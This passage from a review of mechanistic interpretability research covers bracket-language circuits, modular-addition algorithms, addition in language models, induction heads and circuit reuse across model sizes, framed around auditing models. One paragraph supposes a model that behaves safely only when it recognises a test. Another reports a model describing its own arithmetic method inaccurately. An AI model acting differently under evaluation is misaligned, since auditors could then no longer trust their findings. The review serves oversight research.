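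### Different attention patterns for the same brackets

A transformer can also generate bracket languages without the attention pattern that researchers might expect. In the transformer that Yao and colleagues designed by hand for this task, a second-layer head searches for the latest unclosed bracket. But *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* proves that a two-layer transformer can generate nested brackets of any length while giving every earlier position equal weight.

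A transformer can predict the next closing bracket without any attention head locating the opening bracket it matches, because matched brackets can cancel out. Suppose the first layer computes each bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, an opening bracket adds 1 to a slot for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1 from the same slot. After "[()", the round brackets cancel and only the slot for the outer square bracket is above zero. The next closing bracket must therefore be "]", which an MLP layer can read from the slots. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the contributions of matched brackets must balance in any model that is correct on sequences of every length. Very different attention patterns can meet this requirement.

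Training doesn't reliably produce the readable pattern either. The researchers trained small models on strings of two bracket types, nested at most four deep, and every model predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time. They then compared the attention patterns of 40 models that started from different random numbers. On one test string, the average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated entirely at random. When the researchers fixed what the first layer passed on, the difference fell to 0.24, so training is much more predictable when the design is more constrained.

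Some of this variety may come from models that hadn't learned the right algorithm, since many did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Models in which matched brackets came closer to cancelling did better on these strings, and adding a penalty that encouraged cancelling improved the results. Cancelling is a property of the whole computation, and measuring it was informative in a way that looking at a single head's attention pattern was not.

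The researchers proved a similar result about weights. Two transformers that do different things can have an identical weight matrix, so nobody can tell them apart by inspecting that matrix alone. The researchers limit their criticism to methods that examine parts in isolation, and say that it doesn't contradict work on whole circuits. It is also compatible with the results of Sharma and colleagues, who found that their bracket models failed when they blocked attention between matching brackets. It took that intervention to show that the models used this connection, and another model trained on brackets may not use it.

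### Explanations that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation can also match a model closely and still mislead an auditor about new situations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* studies transformers trained on nested brackets and on computer code. It simplifies the models' internal vectors, for example by keeping only the most important directions or grouping similar vectors together, and checks whether the simplified versions still behave like the originals.

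The simplified version matched the original model well on inputs like those in training. The match was worse on bracket strings with unfamiliar structures or deeper nesting, and on code in programming languages that the model hadn't been trained on. The simplified version sometimes failed on new inputs that the original model handled. At other times it did better than the original, which is the more dangerous error in an audit because the simplified version then predicts good behaviour where the model fails.

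More test data of the same kind would not have revealed either error. An auditor who relies on an extracted program needs to compare it with the model on inputs chosen to differ from those used to extract it.

### Choosing between explanations

One response to these competing explanations is to apply stricter tests. The four-unit XOR network fails the InterpBench requirement for spare components whichever pair a researcher picks as the circuit. Suppose the claimed circuit is Or and And, so that Only x is spare. On the input 0, 0 the network should answer 0, but copying in Only x's activity from the input 1, 0 raises the total to 1, and the network answers 1. The other pair fails in the same way, and only a circuit with all four units passes.

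The stricter test gives a truer answer here, but the circuit it leaves is the whole network. Somani found the same trade-off in a model the size of GPT-2, where the bracket circuit that was right on every new prompt included all 144 attention heads. Choosing the smallest circuit that works doesn't solve the problem either, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They favour requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out, and testing each explanation in several ways. Barez and colleagues similarly propose evaluating claims about mechanisms along five dimensions.

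Another response is to test whether two models share a mechanism without identifying it first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by changing only parts that don't affect its behaviour. They measure how well a linear transformation can convert one model's internal activity into another's. If one model is at least as similar to the other as it is to its own variants, the two probably work in the same way.

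They checked this on models that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 models for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of models that followed the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so these differences barely showed in their accuracy.

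The results were less clear on language models. For indirect object identification, similarity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But a few pairs from different families were more similar than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why. To make variants of these models, they also had to rely on circuits that other researchers had extracted. If those circuits are wrong, the variants may not share the original model's mechanism, so the method still needs a trustworthy circuit.

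One can also accept that a model has several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. On this view, an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose.

Whether one explanation is enough for an auditor depends on whether they want to predict the network's behaviour or control it. Either explanation of the four-unit network predicts its answers perfectly. But disabling either pair of units would not stop the behaviour, because the other pair would take over, like the backup route in Somani's model.

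### Auditing without an answer key

The circuits researchers have found in language models are hypotheses. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Even the well-studied circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small can't serve as ground truth, because it doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour. Planting a hidden behaviour in a large model doesn't provide complete ground truth either.

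An auditor can still narrow down the possibilities. A circuit is more credible if several extraction methods agree on it, or if it correctly predicts the effect of a new intervention. Swapping activity in the components that the circuit leaves out is particularly useful because it can reveal a second route to the same behaviour. Nobody can try every combination of components on a frontier model, so an auditor could miss a route that appears only when several change together.

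This matters most when the finding is reassuring. Suppose an auditor extracts a circuit that explains why a model refuses dangerous requests, and the circuit contains nothing that looks like test recognition. The model might also have a second mechanism that produces refusals only when it recognises a test. Both mechanisms would produce the same refusals during the audit, so a faithful circuit for the first would not rule out the second.

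## How small and large models add numbers

Addition is the best available test of whether a mechanism found in a toy model recurs in a large one, because researchers have reverse-engineered it in both. The comparison isn't exact. The small models learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. Language models learn ordinary addition, mostly from text written for other purposes.

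### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The training data contained the answers to 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. For each question, the model scores every possible answer from 0 to 112.

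The trained model places each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and the model stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The attention and MLP layers do this with two identities from school trigonometry, where x and y are the angles of a and b:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

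sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The output weights then compare the result with the angle of each candidate answer c. The model repeats the whole calculation at several frequencies and adds up the results, so the score for c is roughly

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus, here 113.

This sum is always largest at the right answer. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns, which here means that p divides k(a + b − c). If c is right, p divides a + b − c, so every cosine equals 1. If c is wrong, p doesn't divide a + b − c. Because p is prime and k is smaller than p, p doesn't divide k(a + b − c) either, so every cosine is below 1.

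A smaller modulus shows why the model uses more than one frequency. Modulo 7, the sum 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. With frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
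| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with the first frequency alone and by 1.60 with both. Modulo 113, with a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

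The evidence for this circuit is unusually strong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the model's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 followed a simple formula at a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit as it formed. The model had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes through the data. It built the circuit over the next 8,000 passes, while its error on new questions hardly changed. It began to answer them correctly only after that. The researchers could measure this hidden progress only because they already knew the finished circuit. They note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and applies to one task.

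### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and found that a small change to the model can produce a different method. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The kind with ordinary attention learned the Clock, while the kind whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight learned what they named the Pizza algorithm.

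The Pizza algorithm also puts numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, as does the midpoint of 2 and 6. Both pairs add up to 8. On the clock, 10 and 10 also add up to 8, and their midpoint is at 10, directly opposite 4. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the model only has to identify that line to find the sum. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

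The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The Pizza algorithm's score multiplies each cosine from the Clock formula by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. The model compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. The Pizza model was right 32.8% of the time when restricted to one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

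The Clock and Pizza models both answered every question correctly, but they scored the possible answers differently. For each of the Pizza model's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

When Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, models switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher in wider models. Many models learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did, so the best-known circuit in toy interpretability was not typical even of slightly deeper toy models. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

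Later work has found some order in this variety. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network's random initial weights determine which frequencies it uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different circuits all implement the same abstract algorithm.

Some apparent disorder came from the analysis itself. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messier method than those trained to add, with every frequency involved at once, because researchers had been looking for the frequencies that suit addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used a version of the Fourier transform that suits multiplication and found only a few frequencies. The network was turning multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 can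 be calculated by adding the exponents to get 3⁶. Both 8 and 3⁶ leave a remainder of 1. A mechanism that looks messy in a large model might also look simpler if it were described differently, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Periodic features in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for similar waves in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new questions right. The model's output contained waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same height at 8, 18 and 108, so it can indicate the last digit but not the size of the answer. Waves with much longer periods indicated roughly how large the answer was.

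Zhou and colleagues then filtered out one kind of wave at a time. Without long waves in its MLP layers, the model's accuracy fell to 36%, and its answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100 with the last digit still right. Without short waves in its attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and most errors were smaller than 6.

The obvious toy experiment, training a model on addition alone, would not have revealed the mechanism that the language model used. Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment as a control, training a model with the same architecture from scratch. It reached 94.4% accuracy but showed no sign of the periodic features. A smaller model, GPT-2 Small, reached only 54% when trained this way, but 100% when it started with the number vectors of a model already trained on text. Different training settings might have changed the outcome, since the modular-addition models also needed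 the right settings to learn their circuit.

The researchers found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no extra training on addition. They couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but both models' wrong answers were always off by a multiple of 10. These errors fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because a person who forgets to carry a 1 makes the same kind of mistake.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the stronger claim that language models use a form of the Clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the models represent a number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a line that tracks its size. As the number increases, its position on each circle, combined with its position along the line, traces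 a helix.

To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the helix alone, using only nine values, raised it by 7.21. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably store more about numbers than it captures.

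Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. But they could not isolate how the MLP layers combine two helices into one. That step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza or from a memorised table, so their evidence that the model represents numbers as helices is much stronger than their evidence that it adds them with the Clock.

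### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 combine many rules of thumb, which the researchers call a bag of heuristics, rather than following a proper algorithm or simply remembering the answers.

For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a particular last digit or to an even first number. None of these rules determines the answer alone, but together they give 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could classify 91% of the most important neurons by the type of rule they follow.

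They tested the rules by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 points on questions the rule covered, and by less on other questions. Several rules support each answer, so removing one often isn't enough to change it. Questions the model got wrong had slightly more neurons for the rules that applied than questions it got right, but those neurons gave the correct number less support.

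The rules also developed differently from the toy circuit. Across Pythia-6.9B's training checkpoints, the rules accumulated gradually, and they accounted for most of the model's accuracy from the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier method that the rules replaced. They acknowledge that people chose the rule categories, which may not match the model's own structure.

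### Two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output for one prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
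- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The second path works like a memorised addition table for single digits. The first path differs from the method schools teach because the model doesn't carry a 1 to get the tens digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. An auditor therefore can't treat a model's description of its own method as evidence of what happened inside it, even when nobody has trained the model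 to hide anything.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text with no plus sign nearby, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. In such cases the model has to detect that addition would help and then find the numbers to add, and the researchers have not yet explained how it does this. A toy model doesn't have this problem because every input is an addition question.

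### How far the accounts agree

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the mechanism. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a wave with period 2, and several long waves added together can mark out a range such as 150 to 180. Zhou and colleagues' split between size and last digit closely resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

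Researchers still disagree about how language models combine two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use the trigonometric identities, whereas the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it has memorised results for particular combinations. Both explanations could be right for different models or different parts of one model. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama than in the other two models they studied.

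Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the two accounts in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of the layer, take part in addition across several kinds of question. The neurons fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for a wave with a different period. Individual neurons therefore look like simple rules, while the groups together produce a periodic representation of the answer. The study covers one step in one model and doesn't show that every rule Nikankin and colleagues found belongs to such a group.

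### Could the toy circuit have predicted this?

Feucht and colleagues' experiment also comes close to testing the toy result directly, because they asked Llama questions that wrap around, such as which month comes six months after August. Llama represents the months in a circle, and the small models had added numbers on circles, so it was natural to predict that Llama would move six steps around a circle of 12.

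To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The periodic features it uses for the addition have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. When they copied activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, it tended to answer February.

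The intermediate sum also explains some of Llama's mistakes. When it answered a question about months incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, the copied activity still contained the correct sum in 63% of tests. In those tests the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, so someone who expected the toy circuit would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

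The periodic representation carried over from the toy model to language models, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also reports that different language models learn similar representations of numbers. But the toy model's frequencies depended largely on chance, while the periods in language models fit the decimal system. The modular-addition circuit gave good reason to look for periodic representations, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that it inspired their Clock hypothesis. That circuit alone would have given little reason to expect a bag of heuristics or a separate path for approximate size.

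The choice of toy task partly explains this failure. In modular addition, the largest number is next to zero, so an answer has no size to estimate. A Clock with more positions than the largest possible sum would never wrap around, though, so it could do ordinary addition. But Zhou and colleagues' models trained only on ordinary addition didn't develop the language model's mechanism either. They lacked training on text, which gave the language model useful representations of numbers before it had to add them, and which toy tasks leave out by design.

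An explanation of short sums may not even cover longer ones in the same model. Most of these studies used numbers short enough for the model to read each one as a single token. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on numbers of up to eight digits and found that the important attention heads changed with the lengths of the two numbers. The evidence is preliminary because they didn't work out what the heads compute or test the MLP layers, which do much of the adding in the other models.

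## Whether circuits survive growth in model size

In the work on addition, researchers mostly compared language models with small networks never trained on text. Other studies follow a single mechanism from smaller language models to larger ones. To reuse a known circuit, an auditor needs to know whether it also exists in the larger model, whether it matters as much there, and whether the same components implement it.

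### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story introduces a character named Tarn Velloy and later mentions "Tarn", the head finds the earlier "Tarn", attends to the token after it, and raises the score of "Velloy". The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that has marked each token with the one before it, as in the list-copying model that Huang and colleagues decompiled. Researchers at Anthropic discovered the mechanism in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLP layers; one-layer transformers didn't have it.

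Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers of different sizes. Large models were too complicated to trace the mechanism through the weights, so they identified the heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences of tokens.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, every model with more than one layer suddenly improved on this measure at the same time as its induction heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and they described their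 overall case as preliminary and indirect.

Later theory helps explain why training finds this mechanism so reliably. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They proved that training can change the model's parameters in only 19 independent directions, and in experiments three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grew with the square of the input length.

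The claim about in-context learning has held up less well. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then ask for the opposite of an eleventh. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "give the opposite". To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, then replaced a head's output with its average output from prompts with correct examples. They measured how far this restored the right answer.

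Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads initially seemed to harm few-shot learning, but some of those heads also behaved like function vector heads. When the strongest function vector heads were left in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still did serious damage, and the gap between the effects of removing each kind widened as models grew. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

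Induction heads still serve other functions in larger models. On the measure Olsson's team used, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all the induction heads from models predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better. The mechanism therefore survived growth in size, but an auditor who relied on the small models to explain few-shot learning would have examined the wrong heads in a large one.

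In the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Induction heads formed by about step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

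### The indirect-object circuit

Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found in GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters. It performs indirect object identification, for instance by completing "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's contribution at a time with its contribution to a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and noted which replacements weakened the model's preference for "Mary". The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads and three main steps:

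1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice and signal its position. Two of these are induction heads, which here help to flag a repeated name instead of predicting the next token.
2. Inhibition heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

In the full model, the right name scores higher than the wrong one by an average of 3.56. The circuit alone achieves 87% of this margin. But when Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added these backup heads to the circuit, but it was still incomplete. In their hardest test, they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences of up to 87% of the original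 margin.

The researchers did use the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so a text that repeats both names should disrupt it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

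### From one task to another in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times as large, but one kind behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, a few heads lower the score of whichever names they attend to, including the right one. In GPT-2 Medium, a head of this kind attends only to the repeated name, so it helps the model. That head had the largest direct effect of any head.

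They then turned to a task with no indirect objects. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. As in the first task, the model has to copy one of several words in the text. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, or 78%. The main difference was that the colour circuit relied on heads that collect information about the object in the question, not on inhibition heads.

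GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but often copied the wrong one. The inhibition heads, which rule out the wrong name in the first task, were also active in this one, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the score-lowering head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and no correct answer became wrong.

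This repair could not be used in practice, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. Forcing the score-lowering head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but that head would be expected to help once it attends to the wrong answers. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Forcing only those raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the heads that copy the answer then attended less to the wrong colours. The researchers had correctly used the name circuit, found in one model, to predict how components of a larger model would interact on a different task. Both models are from the GPT-2 family, though, and both are tiny by current standards.

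### Across sizes and training runs

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used an automated method to find circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. For the indirect-object task, they also found that models with 160 million or more parameters used the same broad algorithm, which stayed the same during training once it had formed.

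The heads that carried out the algorithm changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance hardly changed. An auditor's list of important heads could therefore go out of date while the description of the algorithm remained correct. The algorithm itself can also change, as it did in a copying model that Huang and colleagues decompiled twice during training.

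The smallest model that could do the task had no heads that simply detect duplicate tokens, while larger ones did. Heads that lower the scores of repeated words worked against the right answer in GPT-2 Small but helped the Pythia models. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. A familiar algorithm may therefore take more work to trace in a larger model.

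In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Sean Trott points out that "the same circuit" can refer to what a component does, where it is, when it forms, how it connects to other components, or what region of weight space it occupies. Trott tested location and timing on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The tests used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size.

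The heads formed at around 1,000 training steps in every model. They appeared slightly earlier and became stronger in the larger models. Their location varied much more, even among models of the same size. In the smallest models, they were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models' predictions relied on them.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models trained on computer code and finds that largely the same concepts have circuits in both, but the circuits are in different layers and build up differently from one layer to the next. Two models are too few to tell whether the training data, the architecture or chance caused these differences.

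Comparisons across sizes can also create patterns that don't exist within any model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), two measures of circuit structure had a correlation of 0.96 when the researchers pooled data from five models, but an average correlation of only 0.01 within individual models. Both measures varied from model to model, which made one appear to predict the other in the pooled data.

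### A skill that small models lack

Comparing a circuit across model sizes requires a task that the smallest model can do. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, may show different trends. Other choices also make agreement across sizes more likely. Wang's team picked the indirect-object task partly because a simple algorithm solves it, and Tigges's team looked in the Pythia models for kinds of heads that earlier studies had described. The behaviours that worry auditors, such as acting differently during a test, may not exist in small models.

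*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) avoided the first of these problems by studying a skill that appeared only in a large model. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter on 68% of multiple-choice questions, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller version scored 32% when the researchers graded it on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't convert it into a letter. The researchers studied only this conversion, which they think small models lack because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because it is difficult.

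Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads. The researchers found 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that together accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct answer letter. When they copied the activity of these 45 components from one question into the model's run on another, the model mostly switched to the first question's answer. Tools developed on small models therefore worked on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small, at least for finding the last components in the circuit.

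Explaining what those components compute was harder. The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The researchers could compress the information that these heads use to find the letter into three numbers per position without harming performance. They guessed that the numbers represent a place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts:

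- Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did deleting the introductory sentence.
- When random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance.
- When numbers replaced the letters, Chinchilla itself did badly, so this test said little about the explanation.

The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the familiar letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues call their explanation partial. The methods for locating components did scale, but the account of what those components compute held only for formats close to the original. The second result is more worrying for an auditor, who needs explanations that hold on unusual inputs. The study therefore only partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, who cite it as evidence that circuit analysis doesn't scale.

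The study also contains some evidence that a large model can build a new skill partly from components also found in smaller models. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, has heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The researchers named these heads content gatherers. Merullo's team later adopted the name for heads with a similar function in the colour circuit of GPT-2 Medium, a model about 200 times smaller.

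### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If circuits recur across model sizes, a small model's circuit should make it easier to find the corresponding one in a larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this on pairs of models from the same family. They scored how important each head and MLP layer in the small model was to a task, and trained a mapping from these scores to predictions for the large model.

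The table gives their results for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For each task, they trained the mapping on the other five. The scores measure how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the large model's behaviour, and higher is better. A random mapping scores 0.25. For the last column, the researchers scrambled the small model's scores before applying the mapping.

| Task | Direct search of the large model | Prediction from the small model | Prediction from scrambled scores |
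|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The small model's scores clearly contained useful information, and on arithmetic the predictions beat a direct search. But most of these tasks were closely related to one of the five used for training, as subtraction is to addition. On the indirect-object task, which was not closely related to any of the five, the prediction was barely better than the scrambled version. Predictions also got worse as the difference in size between the two models increased, and they were much worse for Qwen 2.5, a different model family.

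The work this saves is limited because the researchers must still run experiments on the large model to train the mapping. The mapping is also trained only to reproduce behaviour, so the components it selects may not be the ones the model normally uses.

### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed how language models are trained so that their circuits would be easier to read. They trained models on Python code and forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

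Across 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Replacing everything outside a circuit with its average activity preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely reduced it. The researchers accept that full confidence would require a stricter test, such as causal scrubbing.

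One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quote, and another neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. The 12 parts are individual neurons and channels, so they aren't comparable with the 26 whole attention heads in the indirect-object circuit.

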